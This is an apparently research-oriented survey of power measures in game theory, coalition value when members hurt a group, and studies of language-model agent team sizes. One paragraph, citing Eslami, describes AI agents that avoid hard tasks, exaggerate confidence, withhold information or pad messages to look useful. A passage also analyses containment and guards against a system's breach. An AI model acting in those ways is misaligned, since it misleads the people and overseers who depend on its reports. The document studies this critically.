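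The main result is that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, their POWER adds up to at least c. The total is exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. This is because the players' expected rewards add up to c, and each player's POWER is at least its expected reward, with equality only if it is already responding as well as it can.

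In matching pennies with a prize of 1, suppose both players always show heads. The player who wants a match already gets 1, and the other could get 1 by switching to tails, so their POWER adds up to 2. If both toss fair coins, each has POWER 1/2 and the total is 1. A player who improves its own strategy does not gain POWER, but it leaves the other player fewer mistakes to exploit.

A commenter on the post found this close to obvious and also objected that the measure, unlike the hostile version, requires knowing what the other players will do. The second objection is more serious in practice, because a developer may know what an agent can do but be unable to predict how people will respond to it.

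Stavrianos also suspects that when all players have identical rewards, their total POWER is as high as possible. The safe is a counterexample. Suppose both agents want it open and both play b. Neither can open it by changing only its own action, so each has POWER 0, although each would have POWER 1 if the other played a. The pair could open it by changing both actions, but a measure defined for one player at a time does not capture this.

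### Measures of human power

Heitzig and Potham designed their measures as objectives for AI systems that should preserve people's power. In Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a goal is a set of states of the world that a person might want. The person's capability C for a goal g is the probability of reaching it, discounted for delay. A person's power, in bits, is

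I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g.

They suggest ζ = 2, which favours reliable results. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, can reach four outcomes with probability 1/2 each, which gives log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

The probabilities come from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes and social norms, rather than from a worst case. In the safe game, suppose the other keyholder is equally likely to want the safe open or shut and acts accordingly. If we ignore delay, a person then has capability 1/2 for opening it and 1 for keeping it shut, which gives log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits. Counting only what the person can guarantee would give 0 bits.

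Empowerment, an older measure from information theory, measures how much an agent's actions can influence future states, without reference to goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that empowerment can be high when power over goals is low. For example, a control panel with a thousand display colours offers about 10 bits of influence, even if nobody cares about the colour. In the paper's simulations, empowerment and individual power were correlated, but the measures compared agreed on the best state only about half the time.

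All these measures are for individuals. POWER belongs to one player, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues model one human and one robot. Heitzig and Potham do have a measure for a whole population, but it depends only on the individual powers:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all people, with ξ > 0.

With ξ = 1, one person with 1 bit has P = 1, while two people with 1 bit each have P = 0. Adding anyone with finite power lowers P because it adds a positive term to the sum. The formula gives most weight to the least powerful people, which suits its purpose of comparing situations for the same population. It would be a poor power function for coalitions, since it violates monotonicity whenever someone with finite power joins.

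### Extending the measures to coalitions

A coalition version follows from combining these definitions with the max-min value. The rest of this subsection is a derivation and not a published result. For each goal g, let q(C, g) be the highest probability of g that C can guarantee against everyone else, with secret randomising allowed. Then define

π(C) = Σ q(C, g)², summed over all possible goals g.

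This is the sum in Heitzig and Potham's formula, with guarantees in place of predictions. It omits the logarithm, which would give a value of minus infinity to a coalition that can guarantee nothing. In each of the three games so far, we can take the two opposite results as the possible goals.

| Game | Agent 1 (or a) | Agent 2 (or b) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe with two keys | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Matching pennies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
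| Warehouse gate | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The function is monotone, because no q(C, g) can fall when C grows. It is not always responsive or superadditive. For example, if either of two agents can ring an alarm, and ringing it is the only goal on the list, each has power 1 alone and they have power 1 together because, as with duplicated skills, a second agent that can force the same results adds no power.

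One can also extend POWER to coalitions by fixing the outsiders' strategies and letting the members choose their best joint action for each goal. This version is monotone too, since newcomers can always keep doing what they did as outsiders. But the argument holds only if the remaining outsiders behave the same way after the coalition grows, and rivals often respond to a merger by merging too.

### Outsiders who are neither hostile nor united

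The max-min value assumes that outsiders act as one, want the coalition to fail and know how to make it fail. Often none of this is true. Suppose a coalition needs at least one of ten outsiders to approve a request, and each approves independently with probability 0.3. All ten could refuse, so the max-min value is 0. But the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

Hostile outsiders may also fail to coordinate. Suppose a coalition hides on the left or the right, and two outsiders each search one side and catch it only if both search the correct side. If the outsiders can secretly agree on a random side, they can guarantee catching the coalition with probability 1/2. If they must choose independently, they can guarantee only 1/4. The coalition's max-min value is 1/2 in both cases, because outsiders who choose independently may still both search the side where the coalition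 is more likely to hide. But if the coalition knows the probabilities with which independent outsiders choose, it can escape with probability at least 3/4.

Hostility can also harm the agents who engage in it. A supplier could ruin a customer by refusing to sell, but it would lose the sale. The max-min value gives this threat full weight, even if the supplier would never carry it out.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) use a worst case in an earlier version of their measure, presented in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, but only to reward the robot for making commitments. They model people as planning for the most harmful action that the robot has not ruled out. They state that this assumption is not meant to be realistic, and they calculate people's actual power from how the robot and other people are expected to behave.

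Underestimating a coalition's power is cautious when the coalition is deciding whether to rely on its own strength, but dangerous when someone is guarding against it. Wang argues that containment is trustworthy when the contained system is unable to get around it. But suppose a match in matching pennies were a security breach. Player 1 is "unable" to force a match, yet would still cause a breach half the time against a guard who chooses at random.

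Requiring full inability, as Wang suggests for critical safety variables, does not solve this. Each player in matching pennies already has full inability. If a system can force neither a breach nor its absence, then its guards or other outsiders could cause a breach whatever the system does. It is more useful to treat the guards as the coalition, assume that all the agents they do not trust are hostile and working together, and calculate the probability with which the guards can guarantee that no breach occurs.

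## Why a larger coalition can be weaker

Alpha powers never shrink when a coalition grows, because the old members can carry on as before whatever the newcomers do. The classical case for merging teams rests on the same idea. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues) presents it as the claim that almost every game should be superadditive, because members of a merged team can at worst go back to their separate plans.

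In many games, a larger coalition can be weaker because communication takes time and money, a joint plan is harder to compute than several small ones, and a deadline may pass before a large group has finished planning. A merger of firms can also bring antitrust penalties.

Average and minimum functions fall only when a weaker agent joins. In most of the examples below, the coalition gets weaker even though the newcomer is exactly as good as the existing members.

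### A cost for every pair

Suppose each agent adds 10 to a coalition's value, and each pair of members costs 3 to coordinate. A coalition of k agents has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so its value is

v(k) = 10k − 3k(k − 1)/2.

| Agents | Total contribution | Pairs | Coordination cost | Value | Effect of the last agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 17 | +7 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 9 | 21 | +4 |
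| 4 | 40 | 6 | 18 | 22 | +1 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 20 | −2 |
| 6 | 60 | 15 | 45 | 15 | −5 |

An agent who joins k others adds 10 to the coalition's value but creates k new pairs, each of which subtracts 3, so the agent helps only when joining three or fewer others. A coalition of eight agents is worth −4, which is less than having no coalition.

Pair costs make large coalitions weak only if the costs grow faster than the benefits of size. *Algorithms for Graph-Constrained Coalition Formation in the Real World* (2016) uses a similar function in which the gain from size is |C|^α, with α at least 1. If α = 2, merging groups of s and t members raises the gain by 2st and creates st new pairs, so the merger increases total value whenever a new pair costs less than 2 on average. *Coalition Structure Generation on Graphs* (2014) treats such games in general by splitting a coalition's value into a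 superadditive gain and a coordination cost that rises with size.

The value lost to coordination also depends on which agents have to communicate. If one member coordinates and the others talk only to it, k agents need k − 1 channels instead of k(k − 1)/2. If each channel subtracts 3, six agents are then worth 60 − 3 × 5 = 45 instead of 15, and every further agent adds 7. This assumes that the coordinator can handle any number of channels equally well.

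### Duplicated work and spreading errors

Duplicated work lowers a coalition's value only if the redundant agent costs something to run or interferes with the others. If the work is worth 10 and each agent costs 2 to run, one agent alone has a net value of 8, and adding a second agent that does the same work lowers it to 6.

Errors that spread can do more damage, because the loss grows with the value of everyone else's work. Suppose agents lose nothing to coordination and each adds 10, but each also has a 10% chance of making a mistake that the others build on, which ruins the whole result. The expected value of k agents is then 10k × 0.9ᵏ. It rises from 9 for one agent to 34.9 for nine or ten, then falls to 24.3 for twenty. Once the others' work is worth more than 90, the expected loss from a newcomer's mistakes exceeds its expected contribution.

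Checking work before anyone else uses it therefore allows larger teams. If the checks catch half of the mistakes, the peak moves to nineteen or twenty agents, where the expected value is 71.7.

### Members who want different things

In *Algorithms for Graph-Constrained Coalition Formation in the Real World*, each pair of members lowers a coalition's value by the distance between their opinions, so the value depends on who joins as well as how many. Suppose each agent adds 10, each pair from opposing camps subtracts 4, and pairs from the same camp subtract nothing. Three agents from one camp are worth 30. A fourth from the same camp raises this to 40, but a fourth from the other camp lowers it to 28. Three agents from each camp are worth only 24 together.

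Self-interest, like disagreement, can weaken a coalition. Mojtaba Eslami's *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* lists what AI agents might do if they, or the companies that run them, profit when the agents are used. They may avoid difficult tasks, exaggerate their confidence, withhold information or send unnecessary messages to look useful. How much such a member harms the group depends partly on what the group rewards.

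### Votes that amplify a shared mistake

Adding agents to a majority vote can make it more accurate. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) restates the Condorcet jury theorem, which covers votes between two answers. If the voters are equally competent, independent and more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and tends to 100%.

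Now suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard. Each agent gets an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one 40% of the time. On any one question, the agents answer independently.

| Votes | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 64.4% |
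| 15 | 100.0% | 21.3% | 60.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Voting makes the more common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. The table lists only odd numbers of votes because an even number is exactly as accurate as one vote fewer if a coin toss breaks ties.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, described this mechanism and derived the effect of two more votes. Two extra votes can change the result only if the previous majority was a single vote. If each agent is right with probability p, going from K votes to K + 2 changes the accuracy by an amount proportional to

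[p(1 − p)]^((K+1)/2) × (2p − 1).

Going from one vote to three raises accuracy on easy questions by 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.072 and lowers it on hard ones by 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, so overall accuracy rises. But each further step multiplies the easy term by 0.09 and the hard term by 0.24, so the gain shrinks faster than the loss. From three votes to five, the loss is already larger. Their formula for the best number of votes gives 2.8, which rounds to three.

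The mix of questions determines where accuracy peaks. If fewer than 40% of the questions were easy, accuracy would start falling as soon as votes were added. The paper's main theorem reverses this condition, but the calculation in the appendix supports the version given here. If 90% were easy, accuracy would rise from 85% with one vote to 92.7% with seven, then slowly fall towards 90%. A large panel would still be more accurate than a single agent, so large coalitions are not necessarily a bad choice when the power function is not monotone.

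In experiments with GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, Chen and colleagues found that as the number of calls to the model grew, accuracy sometimes rose and then fell, and sometimes fell and then rose. On AVERITEC, a fact-checking test, it rose and then fell as the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000. A question with more than two options counts as hard if the model gives some wrong answer more often than the correct one. On one hard AVERITEC question, the model gave the correct answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time. Chen and colleagues classed 47% of the questions in a high-school physics test as hard. Newer models will get different questions wrong, but the arithmetic applies to any model for which some questions are hard in this sense.

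Although the agents in the example answer each question independently, their errors are correlated across questions, because all of them do badly on the same half. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N agents as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where p is their average accuracy and ρ the correlation between two agents. Here p is 0.65 and ρ is about 0.27. However many agents vote, the variance never falls below that of about 3.6 independent voters.

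Correlation alone doesn't make accuracy fall; agents must also be more likely to agree on a wrong answer than on the right one. If the agents were right 60% of the time on hard questions instead of 40%, ρ would still be 0.12, but accuracy would rise towards 100%. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that highly correlated errors can lock a majority of language models into a wrong answer. Using different models may not help much, because they often give the same wrong answer, according to a finding by Kim and colleagues cited in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026).

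### Eslami's value function

Eslami combines most of these mechanisms in one formula. For a coalition C working on a task x, the value is

V(C | x) = E[Q − λ₂L − λ₃R − λ₄D].

Q is the quality of the result, L the delay, R the risk of failure or unsafe action, and D the duplicated work and redundant communication. E denotes the expected value, and the weights λ set how much each drawback matters. Each agent also has a running cost cᵢ, which gives the net value

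U(C | x) = V(C | x) − Σ cᵢ, summed over the members of C.

The formula doesn't assume monotonicity even for quality, because conflicting agents can make the result worse.

To choose a coalition, Eslami's method starts with no agents and finds the one that would raise V the most. If the gain exceeds that agent's running cost, the agent joins and the search repeats. Otherwise the search stops. In the pair-cost example, with the coordination cost counted in V and no running costs, the method reaches the best possible coalition, which has four agents, and stops there because a fifth would not raise V.

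The stopping rule has a flaw when running costs differ. Suppose one agent would add 5 at a cost of 6, and another would add 4 at a cost of 1. The method evaluates the first agent first because its gain is larger, then stops because the cost exceeds the gain, although the second agent would be worth adding. Ranking agents by gain minus cost would fix this. But the method would still miss agents that are useful only together, such as the searcher and the coder in the skill game, which are each worth nothing alone.

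Eslami tested the method on 500 artificial tasks with eight simulated agents and six skills. Each agent was very good at one skill, on average half were fairly good at a second, and all were poor at the rest. Quality depended on how good the coalition's best agent was at each skill the task needed. Each agent cost 0.05 to run, and the penalty for duplication rose with the number of pairs of agents, up to 0.16 for all eight.

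| Method | Mean net value | Mean number of agents | Share of the best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use all eight agents | 0.262 | 8.00 | 38.8% |
| Choose a coalition at random | 0.453 | 4.46 | 67.1% |
| Add agents one at a time | 0.671 | 1.96 | 99.5% |
| Check all 256 coalitions | 0.675 | 1.97 | 100% |

This result depends heavily on the costs set in the simulation. Before costs, the work of all eight agents is worth about 0.82, compared with about 0.78 for the best coalitions. But using all eight costs 0.40 to run and 0.16 in duplication, so the improvement in their work is too small to cover the extra cost. Adding agents could not lower quality in this simulation because quality depended on the best member for each skill, and Eslami set delay and risk to zero. The experiment therefore tests the search method but provides no evidence that real agents interfere with one another.

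In further tests with 200 tasks per setting, the method reached at least 99.5% of the best value regardless of skill overlap, running costs or the duplication penalty. It did much worse when certain pairs earned a bonus for working together, reaching as little as 66% of the best value. It also did worse when it relied on noisy estimates of each coalition's value. At the highest noise level, it found the best coalition for only 3.5% of tasks, down from 87.5% without noise, but achieved 79% of the best value. Many coalitions were nearly as good as the best one, so a wrong choice often lost little value.

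Eslami also describes a method that considers each agent once and keeps or discards it at random, with odds that depend on how much each choice helps. If agents have diminishing returns and no coalition has a negative value, the method is guaranteed to achieve at least half of the best value on average. If some values are negative, the guarantee is half the sum of the best and worst values. With twelve agents in the pair-cost example, the best value is 22 and the worst is −78, so the method guarantees only −28, while using no agents gives 0.

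### Leaving harmful members idle

The main reply to all these examples is that nobody has to use every member. If a fifth agent would lower the value from 22 to 20, the other four can leave it idle and keep 22. A coalition's power should then be the best value that any part of it can achieve:

v̂(S) = max v(T) over all T ⊆ S.

This function is the monotone cover of v, a standard concept in cooperative game theory. *On the bargaining set, kernel and core of superadditive games* (1999), for example, uses it under the name "monotonic cover".

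| Agents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with everyone working | 10 | 17 | 21 | 22 | 20 | 15 |
| Monotone cover | 10 | 17 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

The monotone cover never falls when members join, because a larger coalition contains every group that the smaller one could have used. It is also the smallest monotone function that is at least v everywhere, because any such function must give S at least as much as it gives each subset T of S, and therefore at least v(T).

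Eslami's search for the best coalition finds the value of the monotone cover of U, which is the highest U that any subset of the available agents achieves. In the simulation, having eight agents available was therefore worth 0.675 on average, while using all eight was worth only 0.262. Adding agents can lower the value if all of them must be used, but not if the extra agents can be left idle, as long as keeping them available uses no resources.

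The monotone cover is not responsive, since the fifth agent is worth 10 alone but adds nothing to the team. It isn't superadditive either, since two teams of three are worth a total of 42 separately but only 22 when merged. If teams can work separately and their results can be added, a better measure is the superadditive cover, which is the highest total the members can reach by splitting into groups. Aumann and Dreze use it in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* to study the core of games in which players form separate coalitions. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (2014) extends the idea to agents who belong to several coalitions at once.

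In the pair-cost example, the superadditive cover for six agents is 60, because agents working alone avoid all coordination costs. That figure applies to six separate jobs, but not to a single job that needs everyone's results in one place.

Neither cover is always the best a group can do. In the voting example, a group of five can get back to 66.2% accuracy by letting only three agents vote, but it can reach 68.0% by using all five and adopting the minority's answer whenever the vote is 3 to 2. This works because such narrow votes are much more common on hard questions, where the majority tends to be wrong. The extra votes therefore contain useful information that majority rule doesn't use. With very many votes, easy questions would split about 90 to 10 and hard ones 60 to 40, so a rule that overturned only the narrow majorities would be right almost every time.

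To use such a rule, the group has to know how often agents are right on each kind of question. Overturning a narrow majority would do harm if the majority were right. *Minority Sentinel* therefore also uses what happened during the agents' debate to decide whether to overturn a majority.

### When members cannot be left idle

Some members have a right to take part. A committee can't ignore two of its five voters just because the other three would be more accurate without them, and a company can't skip a regulator whose approval it needs. If all six agents in the pair-cost example must take part, their value is 15, regardless of what four of them could do alone.

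Often, a coalition can leave members idle, but idle members still lower its value. Suppose each idle agent lowers it by 1 because the others must keep that agent informed. Five agents are then worth 21, with four working and one idle, and six are worth 20. The value falls again as members join, but by at most 1 for each newcomer, since the group can always leave the newcomer idle.

An idle agent may also interfere. Sandholm and colleagues point out that agents outside a coalition can use up resources it needs or pursue conflicting goals. For example, a fifth agent might reduce the value of the other four from 22 to 19 when left out. If it would cause no damage as a working member, the group should include it and get 20, even though the other four would be better off if it didn't exist. The monotone cover is only correct if idle agents do nothing, so it overstates the group's value here.

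The group may also be unable to tell which agent does the harm. Suppose four agents each add 10 and a fifth subtracts 8, for a total of 32. Excluding the harmful agent gives 40, but excluding one of the others by mistake gives 22. Excluding an agent at random gives an expected total of 25.6, which is worse than keeping all five. Exclusion raises the expected total only if the chance of picking the harmful agent is greater than 5/9. This problem doesn't arise with pair costs, because all the agents are the same and any four give the same total.

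Testing would reveal which agents do harm, but the number of possible tests grows quickly. If nothing is known about the values in advance, any untested coalition could be the best one. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) divides the calculation of these values among the agents, which makes it faster but doesn't reduce the total work. Dividing agents into teams is no easier, since Sandholm and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total without examining at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide n agents, or about 537 million for thirty agents. Adding agents one at a time takes at most 465 evaluations for thirty agents, but the result can fall far short of the best, as the simulated pairs that were worth more together show.

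## Measured performance of teams of language-model agents

Researchers who measure the performance of language-model teams avoid most of this testing by building each team from copies of one model. The copies are interchangeable, so only the size of the team and how its members work together can change the result.

The broadest controlled comparison is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). It tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a team design and a benchmark, across six benchmarks and three families of models. Every team design had the same prompts, tools and computing budget. The December 2025 preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, had 180 configurations and four benchmarks. Its newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the frontier.

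### Five ways to organise a team

Kim and colleagues compared five designs:

- Single: one agent does everything and keeps it all in one memory.
- Independent: several agents work without communicating, and a final step combines their answers.
- Centralised: an orchestrator gives tasks to the other agents and combines their results.
- Decentralised: the agents discuss the task over several rounds and then settle on an answer.
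- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the others, who can also message one another.

Teams in the preprint's main experiments had up to four agents. These are the averages over its four benchmarks:

| Design | Success rate | Turns per task | Extra turns | Messages per turn | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 0 | 0.466 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 0 | 0.234 |
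| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 0.41 | 0.132 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 0.39 | 0.120 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 0.24 | 0.074 |

A turn is one step of reasoning and response. A team's efficiency is its success rate divided by the ratio of its turns to a single agent's. A centralised team takes 3.8 times as many turns as a single agent for about the same success rate, so it is about a quarter as efficient. On average, no team design beats the single agent by much more than a percentage point, and independent teams do almost ten points worse.

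Another metric, error amplification, is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The preprint gives 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. In a Google Research post, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) present the difference as a safety advantage of having an orchestrator. But a single agent fails 53.4% of the time, so even a team that always failed would score only 1.9. From the success rates in the table, the ratio for independent teams is 1.18. The preprint's count of factual errors also shows much smaller differences, with 4.6% more errors in independent teams and 22.7% fewer in teams whose members check one another.

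The computing budgets were also apparently equal for only some kinds of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Kim and colleagues gave every design an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but they report about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents as for centralised teams. Since the two succeeded equally often, the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens by that count.

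### Gains and losses by task

The averages hide large differences between tasks. This table gives the success rates on each benchmark, leaving out the hybrid design:

| Benchmark | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Workbench (office tasks with software tools) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
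| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

On the finance tasks, where one agent can study revenue while others study costs and the market, centralised teams succeeded 81% more often than a single agent. In PlanCraft, the work is hard to divide because each step changes the inventory that the next step depends on, and the team designs succeeded 39% to 70% less often than a single agent.

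Kim and colleagues also scored each benchmark by how many steps its tasks take. Finance-Agent and PlanCraft have almost the same score, 0.41 and 0.42, so task length does not explain why teams gained on one and lost on the other. Whether the steps can happen in parallel explains the difference better, though the evidence comes from very few benchmarks.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression model to predict the success rate from a model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and the coordination metrics. The terms that determine when more agents help are

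a × log(1 + n) + b × B × log(1 + n),

where n is the number of agents and B is the baseline, meaning the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from its mean. More agents raise the prediction if a + bB is positive. In the preprint, a is 0.063 and b is −0.408, so agents help as long as B is below 0.063/0.408, or about 0.15. Kim and colleagues convert this to a success rate of about 45%. A weak single agent should therefore gain from partners, and a strong one should lose. The exact figure is doubtful, because 0.15 standard deviations above a mean of 46.6% should be slightly more than 46.6%.

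The benchmark averages fit the rule only loosely. The finance and web tasks have baselines below 45%, and the best teams beat them. PlanCraft has a baseline above 45%, and every team design scored below it. Workbench has the highest baseline, but decentralised teams still gained three points. The preprint recommends decentralised teams for such tasks, which contradicts its own rule.

The journal version makes weaker claims. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, give its coefficients.

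| | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| Coefficient a (number of agents) | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| Coefficient b (baseline × number of agents) | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| Variation explained in cross-validation | 51.3% | 37.3% |
| Correct choice of best design on held-out configurations | 87% | 87% |

According to Yang and Shi, b is no longer statistically significant after a correction for clustering, which accounts for related results, such as those from one benchmark, providing less evidence than the same number of independent ones. A separate effect of error amplification remains significant (p = 0.030). The preprint described its formula as a universal equation for agent systems, but the journal version calls the threshold a practical selection rule. The message about better models also changed. In January 2026, Kim and Liu wrote that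 smarter models accelerate the need for multi-agent systems, but the journal title suggests that capable models can outgrow them.

Some of the model's fit may be circular, since one of its predictors, efficiency, includes the success rate. The preprint also reports that the model explains 58.9% of the variation in the data used to fit it but 89% on benchmarks that were not used to fit it, which would be very unusual.

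Kim and colleagues then tested the rule on two benchmarks of programming and command-line work, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It correctly predicted whether teams would gain or lose in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, each combination had only 20 tasks, and the test compared the single agent with the best of four team designs. If all five designs had a true success rate of 50% and their results were independent, the best of the four teams would still score about 11 percentage points above that rate on average. This comparison favors the teams, so a correctly predicted gain is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, and a correctly predicted loss is stronger evidence.

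### The rule in customer service

Yang and Shi tested the rule in a pre-registered study on τ²-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. They compared a single agent with a team of three: an orchestrator who talked to the customer, an agent who operated the database and an adviser on company policy. Both used the same model, and the team's limit on written tokens was based on how many the single agent used. The study covered six models and about 7,950 conversations.

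The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic validity checks, and tied in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 44. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

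It remains unclear whether stronger models lose more from teamwork. Luck can produce the same pattern in measured scores. Suppose a single agent and a team both have a true success rate of 50%, and the team scores 50%. If the single agent happens to score 60%, the team seems to lose 10 points, and if it happens to score 40%, the team seems to gain 10. Strong single agents would appear to do worse in teams even though teamwork made no difference. Yang and Shi avoided this problem by measuring each model's ability on other tasks, but their estimate was too imprecise to show a trend in either direction.

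The result may also reflect this particular team more than teams in general. The orchestrator made plans without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run it on the full set of tasks. The choice of simulated customer mattered too. In one case, the team tied with the single agent under the study's customer model but gained 10 points under the benchmark's default one.

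### Adding speakers to a conversation

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) expanded a team from one agent to eight, adding one at a time. The agents speak in a fixed order for three rounds, and each reads everything said before. The first agent then gives the final answer. All agents run on the same model, but each has its own personality, beliefs and field of expertise.

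The models were Llama-3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 72 billion. All date from 2024, and even the larger ones are far weaker than current frontier models. The smaller ones got steadily worse as agents joined. Accuracy for the larger ones sometimes peaked at an intermediate team size:

| Model and setting | Subject | Best team size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | College physics | 2 | 86% |
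| Qwen2.5-72B, fixed text length | Abstract algebra | 4 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, fixed text length | College physics | 3 to 6 | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, open debate | Abstract algebra | 4 or 5 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, open debate | College physics | 5 | 71% |

Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises and then falls as teams grow because the benefit of more perspectives eventually gives way to repetition and conflicting arguments. Larger teams also produce longer conversations, and length alone might confuse a model, so Li and colleagues added meaningless filler to make all conversations equally long. Accuracy still fell in the largest teams in these fixed-length tests, which supports part of their explanation.

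One transcript shows how reasoning fails when several agents share it. Three agents had to find every number from 0 to 4 that solves an equation modulo 5. They checked 0 and 1 correctly, then used the wrong formula to check 2. None of them noticed the error or checked 3 or 4. They agreed that 0 was the only solution, but 4 is also a solution.

The claim that performance generally rises and then falls as teams grow is weaker than the explanation for it. The claim applies only to systems in which at least two team sizes do as well as a single agent, which excludes systems that get worse from the start. When Llama-3.1-70B agents spoke in sequence, accuracy in formal logic fell from 59% with one agent to 25% with eight. In philosophy it fell from 94% with one agent to 61% with four, then recovered to 75% with eight, as agents repeated the majority's answer.

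The exact team sizes at which performance peaks are also uncertain. Each subject had only 17 questions, which every team answered three times. In the fixed-length algebra test, the drop from 73% with four agents to 65% with eight is a difference of four answers out of 51. For Llama-3.1-70B in physics, the appendix gives the best team size as four in one place and seven in another.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1. When all systems had the same tools and rules for submitting answers, at most one of the six beat the single agent. A summary on DAIR.AI's website mistakenly gives this paper's title to a different study.

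### Where larger teams help

The probability that at least one agent is right cannot fall as a team grows. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), it rose from 34% for one agent to 54% for thirty on school maths problems. This probability is the champion function for a group that always recognises a correct answer. A group that sometimes fails to recognise one scores lower. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) models the skill of choosing among members' answers and finds that the best team size is one when the team lacks this skill.

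In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026), the best size for a team of GPT-5 agents that ranks possible answers depends on how the ranking is scored. The top answer is most often correct with three agents and less often with seven or nine, but the chance that the correct answer is in the top ten keeps rising with team size. A doctor who wants a list of diagnoses to investigate would therefore prefer a larger team, while one who wants a single diagnosis would prefer three agents.

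Some apparent gains from teamwork come from agents reconsidering their answers, which they can also do alone. In the school maths experiment, letting agents revise their answers after reading one another's raised accuracy by 26.5 points with one partner and 26.6 points with 29 partners. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared debate with having agents recheck their own work. On hard maths problems, rechecking added 18.2 points and debate added 16.4.

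New members are more useful when they bring new information. In the Flag Game, each agent sees only part of a flag, and the group has to name the country. Shaw reports in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, a post for the company NTT Research, that accuracy rose as groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, then fell in larger groups of up to 128. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the right country, but 64 split between two answers. The group's organisation mattered too. GPT-4o agents reporting to a GPT-5.4 manager did best, while the same arrangement with a GPT-4o manager did much worse. The underlying study is still under review.

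Copies of even a very capable model may add little information. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 correctly interpreted teammates' behaviour in the card game Hanabi 87% of the time. Three copies were equivalent to only 1.1 independent observers, because they tended to make the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong only about 0.2% of the time. Letting the model use 13 times as many tokens did not change its accuracy.

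Larger teams have performed better in some designs that limit communication. In *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), each agent reads at most two others' answers per round. Going from four to nine agents raised average accuracy by 1.5 points with one small model and 1.8 with another. Li and colleagues cite MacNet, in which information passes only between neighbouring agents and performance kept improving, at a slowing rate, with hundreds or thousands of agents.

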